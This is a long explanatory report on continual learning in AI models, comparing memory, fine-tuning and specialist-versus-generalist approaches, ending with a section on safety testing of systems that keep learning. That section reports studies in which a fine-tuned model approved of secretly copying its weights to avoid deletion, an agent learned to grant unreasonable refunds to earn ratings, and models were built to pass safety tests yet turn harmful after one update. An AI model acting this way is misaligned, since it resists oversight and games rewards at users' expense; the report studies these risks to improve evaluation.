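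1. **Score each unit's usefulness.** The algorithm multiplies the size of the unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keeps a running average of the result. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. If a unit's output is always zero, so is its score.
2. **Replace a few of the least useful.** The algorithm skips units that are too new to judge and selects the lowest scorers among the rest. It does this very slowly. With 2,000 eligible units and a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, it would replace one unit every 50 steps.
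3. **Reset the unit's connections.** It gives the unit small random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the network's answers at first. Training then gives it outgoing weights if it turns out to be useful.

With these additions, the networks kept learning new pairs well through thousands of tasks. Dohare and colleagues also tested a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk while the friction between its feet and the ground changed from time to time. A standard reinforcement learning method got worse as the changes continued, but continual backpropagation with a small penalty on large weights kept the robot walking well.

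Loss of plasticity and catastrophic forgetting are separate failures, and fixing one can make the other worse. The photograph experiment scored networks on how well they learned each new pair and did not require them to remember earlier ones. The usefulness score depends on recent activity, so a unit that mattered only for last year's tasks may score low now and be among the first replaced. The experiments also used much smaller networks than today's language models, and changed tasks far more often than most language models face after release. They show that standard training can gradually reduce a network's ability to learn, but not how soon this would happen to a large language model updated daily.

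### Memory at several speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, suggest letting different parts of a model learn at different speeds. They compare today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their distant past and the last few minutes but can't form new long-term memories. A standard language model has only two speeds. Its attention mechanism, which relates the words in the context to one another, responds to every new word, while its feedforward layers, which hold much of what it learned in training, never change after release.

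Their alternative, a continuum memory system, has several blocks of weights that update at different rates. Blocks that update more often adapt faster but also forget sooner. When a fast block loses something, the system may be able to recover part of it from a slower block, which keeps knowledge for longer.

A simplified example shows why this could work. Suppose a supplier has charged £10 for years, charges £20 for three weeks, and then returns to £10. Two memories of the price start at £10. Each week, the fast memory moves halfway to the latest price, and the slow one moves 1% of the way.

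| | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | £10 | £20 | £20 | £20 |
| Fast memory | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| Slow memory | 10 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 10.3 |

By the third week, the fast memory is close to the new price, while the slow memory is still close to the old one. A system with both can use the fast memory during the increase and return to the slow one afterwards. It still has to choose between them, and if the increase is permanent, the slow memory will be wrong for months.

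Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope that combines a continuum memory with a component that learns how to update itself. They report promising results on tests that include learning new languages, learning new object categories and answering questions about new documents. They present Hope as a proof of concept, so it doesn't show whether the design would work in a leading commercial model.

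Researchers have since developed the idea in at least two ways. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) imitates the memory system outside the model, using one store for recent prompts and responses and another for those that seem frequent or important. On a benchmark of 310 prompts, the system found a usable stored response 47.7% of the time. This saves computation, but returning an old answer is very different from the learning Behrouz and colleagues had in mind.

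*UniMem* (2026) stays closer to the original goal, though with a different design. It stores records of rare tasks and retrieves them when needed. It moves recurring patterns into separate blocks of weights, then selects a block for each task. With 100 tasks and a small language model, UniMem gave exactly the right answer 47.6% of the time, compared with 40.5% for a method that compresses each task into a single token. Separate blocks prevent new tasks from overwriting old ones, but the memory grows as new patterns recur, and the system has to choose the right block every time.

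A model could also change its own weights. In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues released a paper on a language model that does this. Downes (2026) writes in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that the hard part is working out which of 27 billion weights to change. The researchers gave models broken versions of themselves to repair, and larger models did this better. Downes thinks the paper could come to be seen as a major turning point. The result is impressive, but repairing damage means recovering an ability the model had before. Learning a new job is harder in one respect, because no earlier version of the model could do it.

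### Comparing eight methods

These methods are difficult to compare because researchers usually test each one on problems that suit it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, released in July 2026, tested eight methods on the same sequences of tasks. Most of its tests used Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model with 8 billion weights. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, improve the model's instructions without changing its weights. The other six were a form of test-time training, ordinary fine-tuning, GRPO, SDFT, SDPO (which is related to SDFT), and Cartridges, which compresses documents into a small block that the model loads before answering.

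The comparison measures forgetting as backward transfer:

backward transfer = average of (final score on a task − score just after learning it)

If a model scores 80% on tax questions just after studying tax and 60% after learning two other subjects, its backward transfer on tax is −20 points. A positive figure would mean that later learning had helped with the earlier subject.

In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. With GEPA, its finance performance quickly improved by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when it moved on to biology. ACE had the same problem to a lesser degree. Only SDFT finished with scores at or above the model's starting level in all three subjects. SDFT's teacher in this test was the model from the end of the previous stage, so training kept pulling the student back towards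 its earlier behaviour.

Part of GEPA's loss may come from answer formats rather than lost knowledge. Each subject required its own format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so a prompt rewritten for biology could cause every financial answer to be marked wrong. The test also did not allow saving the finance prompt and reusing it for financial questions, which a practical harness could do. The result is still a good reason not to keep all of a model's lessons in one set of instructions that it constantly rewrites.

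The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and checked whether learning them damaged the model's knowledge of facts that hadn't changed. Distillation did badly, with SDFT's score on unchanged facts falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. SDFT's teacher was an earlier version of the model, which helps preserve old skills but is unhelpful when the old version is wrong. GEPA improved most on the changed facts, but it had an advantage because its search for better prompts used a validation set containing such facts. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO had the best balance, gaining 1.6 points on average while the model kept most of its other knowledge.

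However, many of the Wikipedia edits changed only formatting or wording. When the researchers kept only factual changes and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer damaged the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. So online reinforcement learning was among the best methods for updating facts, but the model still got most of them wrong. Each stage had only about 16 training steps, and a longer run might have changed the result.

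Noisy rewards caused GRPO more trouble in the third test, which asked the model to read a company's annual report and predict whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Shares in good companies often fall for unrelated reasons, so a sensible prediction can get a reward of 0 while a foolish one gets 1. GRPO reinforced whichever predictions happened to be right, and its accuracy dropped on both past and future years. ACE learned to fit past years but failed on later ones. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%.

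That 62% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers set aside only 50 reports from each year for testing. On a single year, 62% would mean 31 correct predictions, where guessing would average 25 and would get 31 or more about 6% of the time.

The last test, which is the closest to office work, had models complete chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. With ACE's playbook of advice from earlier attempts, a larger Qwen model completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Fine-tuning on a stronger system's successful runs raised the small model from 0% to 40%. That gain shows how well the small model can copy an expert rather than how well it learns from its own experience. Both models still failed nearly all ten-step chains.

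The comparison suggests that the choice of method should depend on the kind of change. Notes and prompts are quick to update and can be enough for procedures. Distillation is better for adding skills without losing old ones, and online reinforcement learning is promising for correcting a model's beliefs if the rewards are reliable. These results come mainly from one small model with its reasoning mode off, and no training sequence had more than six stages. They don't show which method would work best in a much larger model, or whether any of them would preserve its ability to learn over thousands of updates.

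### Oak Lab and the claim that forgetting is curable

Sutton and Javed think better combinations of existing methods will not be enough. In July 2026 they left Keen Technologies, the AI company founded by the game developer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab. In his announcement, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab ultimately aims to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. The company says its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data (BetaKit, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

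Oak Lab's goal is extremely ambitious. In the July comparison, each stage of training took up to an hour on eight H100 processors, for a model less than a hundredth the size of the one Oak Lab wants to build. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so eight of them could use as much energy in that hour as Oak Lab's agent would in nearly 12 days.

Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's proposed design. Every part of the system learns continually, including its model of the world, and the system keeps forming new concepts from its experience. Each weight has its own step size, which determines how far a single training step can move it, and the system learns that step size too. Sutton has acknowledged that parts of the plan depend on first getting deep networks to learn continually.

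According to Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with the pair, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published algorithm doesn't establish this, because it was designed to restore plasticity and may discard units that old tasks still need. But giving each weight its own step size could help. In the tax example, a system that learned to give *w*₁ a step size close to zero would learn the overseas rule without losing the domestic one, and wouldn't have to store any old invoices. It could raise the step size again if the domestic rule changed. It is easy to see which of two weights to protect, but nobody has yet shown that a system can work this out for a trillion weights while its tasks keep changing.

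Evidence from language models so far shows that developers can delay forgetting, sometimes by a lot, but not prevent it. Sutton could fairly reply that these experiments used the methods he wants to replace. His big world hypothesis also implies that some forgetting is desirable, since an agent much smaller than its world can't remember everything. If so, a cure would make the agent forget only what it is unlikely to need. Half-lives don't measure this, because they give useless and vital memories equal weight.

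To test the claim, researchers could train a network of fixed size on several hundred tasks without letting it store old examples. Only some of the tasks would recur. If forgetting is curable in Sutton's sense, the network should stay good at the recurring tasks, learn the last new task as quickly as the first, and forget little except the tasks that never recur.

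## One general model or many specialists

A network that passed such a test would be a single system that could learn one job after another. Goldfeder and colleagues think separate specialists would do better. They want AI to learn quickly, but they argue that a system with limited resources does best when it concentrates on a few tasks. They note that a species with traits suited to many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them, and that competition in markets eliminates firms that perform poorly. They expect the same pressure to eliminate AI models that are too expensive or too unreliable in the fields that matter.

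Goldfeder and colleagues oppose using one AI to fold both proteins and laundry. Natnael Getahun, who responded to the paper on a personal blog in March 2026, asks why not, if the AI is cheap and really good at both. Getahun argues that a species is stuck with its limits, while developers can change a model's computing power, cost and design.

The reasoning also has a gap, because a system might learn each job quickly because it is broad. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes robot models trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations that included more than 500 tasks. Researchers then fine-tuned copies of these broad models into specialists for single tasks. The specialists needed fewer demonstrations to match models trained only on the one task, and they did better overall when given the same number. SAI also has to be able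 to learn any task that people can do, which is a form of breadth. The case for separate specialists therefore depends on how much performance a system loses by being broad.

### When tasks compete

A model that learns several tasks together can do worse on one of them than if it had learned that task alone. Researchers call this negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute it to tasks that compete for the network's capacity or require conflicting changes to its weights. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, which comes from learning tasks one after another, negative transfer can occur even when training mixes all the tasks from the start.

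Suppose a firm wants to predict how late two customers will pay. Each customer's payments vary around an average with a standard deviation of six days. The firm can estimate each average from that customer's own invoices, or pool the invoices and use one average for both. The table shows the expected squared error of the estimates.

| | 4 invoices each | 100 invoices each |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 9 | 0.36 |
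| Pooled, true averages 10 and 12 days | 5.5 | 1.18 |
| Pooled, true averages 10 and 30 days | 104.5 | 100.18 |

With four invoices per customer, pooling helps if the customers are similar, because it halves the part of the error that comes from chance. With 100 invoices per customer, chance matters little, and treating the customers as identical adds more error than it removes. If the customers are very different, pooling makes the estimates worse with any amount of data. A large neural network can avoid using one number for both customers by learning what they have in common and storing the differences separately, if it has enough capacity and training produces that solution.

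Experiments have found that training a language model on one subject can help or harm its performance on others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's average puzzle score from 9.07 to as much as 24.08, but made it worse at coding. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) compares training a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on one subject at a time and on four together. Joint training gave clearly worse results in mathematics, chat and following instructions, and slightly worse results in coding.

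*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found the opposite for mathematics. On 30 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each, a model trained on several subjects did better than a mathematics-only model on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. If each of the 27 differences were a coin toss, a split at least this favourable would come up about 22% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the other subjects helped, though there is also little sign that they did much harm.

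The losses can look bigger in robotics. In *UniDex-ViTac* (2026), a single policy for a robot hand succeeded 68.3% of the time across ten objects, 26 percentage points less than specialists that each handled one object. But the specialists had privileged information that the general policy lacked, so breadth doesn't explain the whole gap. The general policy had learned from the specialists' successful attempts. Another policy, which practised on all ten objects from the start, succeeded only 56.0% of the time at the end of its training. Specialists can therefore be a useful step towards a generalist.

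### The √n theorem

Dhar and colleagues argue for breadth mathematically, claiming that learning or testing on *n* related tasks tightens the bound on a model's error by a factor of about √*n*.

The √*n* comes from averaging. The random error in an average of *N* independent measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. With *m* examples of one task, the bound is of the order of 1/√*m*. With *m* examples of each of *n* tasks, the model has *nm* examples in total, and Dhar and colleagues give a bound of the order of 1/√(*nm*). Ignoring constants and logarithms, going from one task to 25, with 100 examples per task, would cut the bound from 0.1 to 0.02.

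The bound applies only if the tasks are independent draws from a single distribution and one model handles all of them. It limits only the gap between the model's measured average error and its true average error over that distribution, so a model that does very badly on every task could still have a very small gap.

The proof doesn't quite support the formula. Its main step produces a sum of two terms, 1/√*m* for the limited examples of each task and 1/√*n* for the limited number of tasks. With the figures above, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Dhar and colleagues then replace it with 1/√(*nm*) without deriving the replacement. The number of tasks does limit how accurately a test can estimate a model's average error. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% on half of all tasks and 30% on the other half. Someone who tested it on unlimited examples of four random tasks would still typically misjudge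 its average by about five percentage points, because the four might include too many easy or hard ones. That uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the theorem is a good reason to test a model on many tasks.

This comparison is a weaker reason to train on many tasks, because the broad model gets *n* times as much data. A specialist with all 2,500 examples on its own task would also have a bound of 0.02. Training on many tasks helps more when nobody can get more examples of the task itself but examples from related tasks are plentiful, as with the customers who had only four invoices each.

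*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a different result in favour of breadth. If a general model predicts as well as possible across a mixture of tasks, it matches every specialist on that specialist's own task. A specialist that ignores distinctions its task doesn't need will do worse on tasks that do need them. But the proof assumes that the general model has reached the best possible performance, and negative transfer is a reason to doubt that it will.

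### Experts inside one model

Many large models already divide up their work internally. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, the highest-scoring ones process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each of these layers and uses eight for each token. Goldfeder and colleagues call this design "a technological acknowledgment" that sharing all of a model's weights has limits. But developers also use it to save computation, since only the selected experts run for each token.

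The experts divide the work by subject less neatly than their name suggests. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined three models on questions from nine subject areas, including law, mathematics and biology. It measured the overlap between two subjects as the number of heavily used experts they share, divided by the number heavily used in either. Two subjects that share seven of their top eight experts use nine between them, so their overlap is 7/9, or 0.78. If they share all eight, it is 1. All three models averaged about 0.87. The most-used experts seemed to handle reasoning structure and grammar, while less-used ones seemed to hold subject knowledge.

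However, Wang and colleagues normally recorded the routing at the last token of each question. If all the questions ended with the same word, such as "Answer:", that alone would make the routing look similar across subjects. *RouterInterp* (2026) sorted text by source rather than by subject and also found that routing mostly varied little, though a few experts were used much more for one source than for others. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked at individual neurons and found more specialisation, with some experts holding more than the usual share of a subject's neurons in every subject area and layer it studied.

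Whatever the experts specialise in, they train together and run as one model. Routing is therefore evidence that specialised parts are useful, but not that developers should build separate systems. Routing may even help a broad system adapt. *Di-BM* (2026) reports that it reduced interference between a robot's tasks and let the robot learn new ones from less data. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a generalist might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization". That exception makes their prediction difficult to test, because they could describe any general model that matched a specialist as having specialised internally.

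### Protein folding and the bitter lesson

Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its designers chose the architecture and training for that one task, and it predicted shapes more accurately than earlier systems had.

General models are still very bad at writing out protein structures without tools. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier chat models on this in *Calpha*. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' averages ranged from 0.147 to 0.224, while chains drawn at random scored between 0.138 and 0.149. ESMFold, a specialist system, averaged between 0.762 and 0.905 on three larger test sets. The chat models were tested on proteins of at most 300 amino acids, so very long chains can't explain their low scores.

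Liu and colleagues then connected a specialist folding system to Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model, and trained the two together. The combination scored 0.808, 0.635 and 0.900 on the three test sets. A version without the language model scored slightly higher, at 0.822, 0.682 and 0.917, though its training also differed in other ways. The language model's accuracy on 350 general questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or 25 fewer correct answers, after training in which three-quarters of its language data was about proteins.

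This illustrates what Goldfeder and colleagues predicted, although a model with more than 9 billion weights might have more room for both skills. A general model can also call a folding program as a tool, as some research agents already do, so it keeps its other abilities and the scientist still works with one system.

In 2019 Sutton described what he called the bitter lesson, that methods able to use more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson and reconcile it with AlphaFold's success by distinguishing domain knowledge from domain focus. As computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. SimpleFold, the system that Liu's group connected to Qwen, is an example. It uses a standard transformer, the kind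 of network behind language models, but works only on proteins.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that focus will always help more than scale. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large general science model with Biology-Instruction, a biology specialist. Both learned from the same underlying biological data, though the general model's version was worded more fluently. The general model scored 78.14 to the specialist's 2.57 on a protein fluorescence test, and 72.70 to 19.79 on a protein function test. It was also much bigger, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of breadth from that of size, but a developer choosing between the two would still pick the general model.

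### General and specialised models in medicine

Medicine has more direct comparisons, but their results conflict. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American doctors to judge pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The questions came from doctors who used OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. A system's win difference is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

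| System | Win difference on accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted finished the evaluation. On questions from HealthBench, an outside benchmark, its advantage in accuracy fell to 14.1 points. Feng and colleagues also discuss an earlier study in which general models did better than specialised tools on questions that clinicians had put to ChatGPT. In both studies, the questions came from the kind of tool that did better. Each tool may be better at answering what its own users ask, an advantage of specialisation that a standard exam would not measure.

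In *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2, a general model, scored 39.2%, well ahead of every specialised medical model, including MedGemma 27B, which scored 5.9%. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern in science, where 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four specialised ones averaged 25.0%. But as *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* notes, such models also differ in age, size and overall ability, so these results don't show that medical training is useless.

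Comparing models from the same family reduces that problem. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a medically trained version of Llama-3.1-8B against its general counterpart. The medical version did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident. But *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* found that MedGemma lost only a little general ability compared with Gemma 3 models of the same size, and that it beat much larger general models on medical images. The smallest MedGemma cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. A hospital that reads thousands of scans a day could therefore have good reason to choose the specialist even if a general model were slightly more accurate.

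Narrowing a model's job can improve its performance even if its weights stay the same. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models, and most did 10% to 30% worse as general agents than in settings designed for one field. Combining general and specialist models can also help. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that general language models and specialist medical models working together significantly outperformed either kind alone on three clinical tasks.

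### World models and AMI Labs

Goldfeder and colleagues think that specialists should start from a shared base of general knowledge, and that self-supervised learning is a good way to build it. In self-supervised learning, the training program hides part of the data and has the model predict it, so nobody has to label the answers. Language models also learn this way, by predicting the next word, but Goldfeder and colleagues want to change what the model predicts.

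They prefer models that predict a compact representation of what will happen. Suppose a camera records a ball rolling past a tree. A small black-and-white frame of 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 numbers, most of which describe leaves. The ball's position and velocity take only four numbers, which are enough to plan how to catch it. A model trained to predict every pixel will use much of its capacity on leaves whose movements nobody could predict.

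LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) uses two networks. The encoder turns each part of an image or video into a list of numbers, and the predictor uses the list for the visible part to predict the list for the hidden part. Training compares the predicted list with the encoder's list for the hidden part, so the model doesn't have to predict the missing pixels. If the encoder produced the same list for everything, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so JEPA's designers have to prevent that.

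A world model predicts what each action will lead to, and a system can use it to plan. The system predicts the results of several actions and tries the most promising one first. This should help it adapt, because it can rule out some bad actions without trying them. Dreamer 4, another of Goldfeder and colleagues' examples, trains an agent inside a world model. They don't insist on any one architecture, and a language model can build a world model by other means, as GPT-6 Astra did with its programs for ARC Prize's games.

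LeCun has also founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models, so he has a commercial interest in the architectures that the SAI paper recommends. The company has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. At a conference in July, he called large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

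In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero released a study of a small model trained on well-chosen data. They say the model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026). That would be an impressive reduction in size, but a better picture of the world matters for SAI only if it helps a system learn new tasks faster.

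### Do small errors ruin long tasks?

Goldfeder and colleagues have another reason for wanting to replace language models. They say that the errors of a model that writes one token at a time grow exponentially with the length of its output. The argument comes from LeCun, who expressed it as a formula:

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

Here *e* is the chance of an error at each token and *n* is the number of tokens. With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance that the whole output is correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%.

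The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that every token is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that a single error permanently spoils the output. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues instead that a small share of key tokens carries most of the risk and that models often correct themselves as they write. If only ten of the 100 tokens could go seriously wrong, the chance of success would be 0.99^10, or about 90%.

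Correction makes an even bigger difference. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses two rates to analyse how models revise their work, one for fixing wrong answers and one for spoiling right ones. Suppose correct work has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step. The table shows the chance that the work is correct after a given number of steps, depending on how often the model fixes an error.

| Chance of fixing an error at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
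|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 20% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

The top row is LeCun's formula. In the other rows, the chance of success stops falling once the model fixes errors as fast as it makes them.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula, not fitted to data, for mistakes that stay in the context and mislead the model. An error rate that started at 1% and grew by 2% of itself at each step would reach about 7% by the hundredth step. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives stronger evidence that errors build up. Its formula, based on small errors accumulating across the context, accurately predicted three leading models' performance on eight kinds of simple task, over 200,000 prompts. LeCun was right that long outputs are risky, but his formula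 is a poor guide to what a whole system can do.

Mathematical proofs from 2026 are strong evidence against the argument that a model's errors must compound over long chains of reasoning. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, found by some 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, according to Live Science. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both came with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. With an uncorrected 1% chance of error at each step, a 10,000-step proof would have about a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of being entirely right.

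These systems succeed partly because a checker can reject a faulty step and let the model try again. The checker also makes repeated attempts useful. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and the checker can find it. Without a checker, someone has to work out which of the ten to trust. Errors are therefore a bigger danger in work such as legal advice or a business plan, where nothing can check every step.

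World models also accumulate errors. When a model predicts 100 steps ahead, each prediction builds on the one before, so a small mistake about a ball's speed becomes a large mistake about where it will land. The usual remedy is to plan a few steps, act, observe the result and plan again. Language models do much the same when they run their code and read the error messages.

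## Safety testing and oversight of a system that keeps learning

A safety test describes only the version of a model that the developer tested, and a model that remembers how it fixed one error may handle the next job differently. If a system can learn new tasks during use, it is harder to establish before release that it lacks dangerous abilities, because it could gain them later. Epoch AI gave this as a reason to track whether models learn from practice. At the time, in July 2026, models hardly improved with practice at Epoch AI's board game, but the best models now do improve.

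Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a test network ten times, wiping its memory after each attempt, and it fails every time. This is good evidence that a fresh copy can't break in, but much weaker evidence that a copy with notes from a thousand attempts can't. A better test would let the model practise for as long as a determined user might before scoring it. That would take far longer, and the evaluator would have to guess how much practice is enough.

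Learning can also change what a system will do. Researchers have tested this by giving models new facts, training data and memories.

### Teaching a model an invented fact

In *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, Juggins (2026) invented a 2027 report in which a prestigious research group concludes that the most advanced language models count as moral persons. Juggins fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 6,903 made-up documents supporting the story, then compared the fine-tuned model with the original.

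One test had 50 questions about an AI that takes bitcoin from its user and says it deserves the money for doing degrading, unpaid work. The share of answers that sympathised with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38%. Putting a summary of the report in the original model's context raised the share even more, so keeping the weights fixed would not have prevented the change.

Juggins also had another AI model question both versions in seven scenarios, up to five times each. In a conversation about AI welfare, the fine-tuned model called itself a "moral person", although the invented report covered only 11 models from 2027 and Qwen3 was not one of them. It also approved of secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion, but considered it illegitimate to disable a shutdown. In five workplace scenarios, including one where the model learns it is about to be replaced, the two versions behaved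 much the same. In the seventh scenario, the fine-tuned model kept inventing tool calls, which obscured any effect of the new belief.

The number of conversations was small, and approving of an act in an interview is not the same as doing it. Still, an evaluator who ran only the five workplace scenarios would have concluded that nothing had changed. The evaluator would have needed to know what text the model had been given to see that AI welfare was worth asking about.

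### When reasoning hides the change

Evaluators can also ask the right questions and still miss a change because of how they run the model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from copy to copy. Kaplan then asked 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed, a topic unrelated to medicine.

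The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers fell, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

Both rows describe the same weights. With reasoning on, the model works through a question in writing before it answers. A developer who tested the 75% copy with reasoning on would have found almost no change, but a customer who turned reasoning off to save money would have got a much worse system. Kaplan found no sign that the model was concealing bad intentions, since its written reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers. Even replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide part of the change.

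Few real updates would contain this much bad advice, and Kaplan tested only two small models, one of which has no reasoning mode. But running a safety test with reasoning both on and off takes little extra effort, so developers have no good reason to skip it.

### When memory changes behaviour

Memory can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and write down reusable strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before the tasks, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. Telling it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to only 66.9%.

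The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent behaved safely until about the sixtieth, then became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund request, and had learned from this to associate refunds with good ratings. Shao and colleagues also studied models that retrained their own weights, and in those models safety declined gradually.

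A new note can matter as much for safety testing as a new set of weights, since a developer who tests only when the weights change would have missed the refund problem.

### Why tests before an update are not enough

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that no amount of questioning a model before an update can guarantee how it will behave afterwards, because two networks with different weights can give identical answers and still be affected differently by the same training step.

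This can happen with only two weights. Suppose two networks each multiply their input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂. Network A has weights of 1 and 1, and network B has weights of 10 and 0.1, so both return their input unchanged. Each then takes one training step on the same example, in which an input of 1 should give 1.2. The step size is 0.1, and training minimises half the squared error.

| | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Output for an input of 1 |
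|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B before | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| A after | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| B after | 10.002 | 0.3 | 3.00 |

A moves slightly towards the right answer, while B far overshoots it. Nobody could have predicted the difference from the outputs alone.

Bakman and colleagues used the same idea to build language models that passed standard safety tests but gave harmful answers after one training step on harmless data. They made the models fragile on purpose, so the result doesn't show how common this fragility is in ordinary models. It still means that certifying a model once isn't enough to trust every later version. They conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after the update.

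### Testing, limiting and undoing updates

Testing a system again after each update can miss a gradual decline if each version is compared only with the one before it. Kaplan's method can reliably detect a change of about 8 points in a model with its reasoning turned off. If a system gets one point worse each week and the developer compares each version with the previous week's, no single comparison is likely to detect the decline, even though the system is 20 points worse after 20 weeks. Comparing every version with the one originally approved would detect it. Detecting changes half as large would take four times as many questions.

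Testing is much harder when each customer has a private copy that keeps learning. A company with 1,000 customers, each with a copy that updates weekly, would have 52,000 versions to test in a year. At the usual 5% significance level, about 2,600 would fail by chance even if no copy's behavior had changed. The company could retest the failures and check only a sample of the rest, but it would then miss some copies that had gone wrong.

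Developers can reduce the need for testing by limiting what may change. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that even harmless training data often weakens safety, and that the examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, do the most damage. Leaving those examples out preserved much more of the model's safety training, and the model still learned new tasks competitively. However, an example may have a large gradient because it contradicts what the model already knows. McDonald wants a system that can unlearn its preconceptions, and this filter could remove some of the examples it most needs for that.

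Limits on memory are easier to understand. A firm could let its assistant save notes about invoice layouts but not about when a payment needs approval. The harness would have to enforce this limit, because an assistant that can edit its own rules can also remove them.

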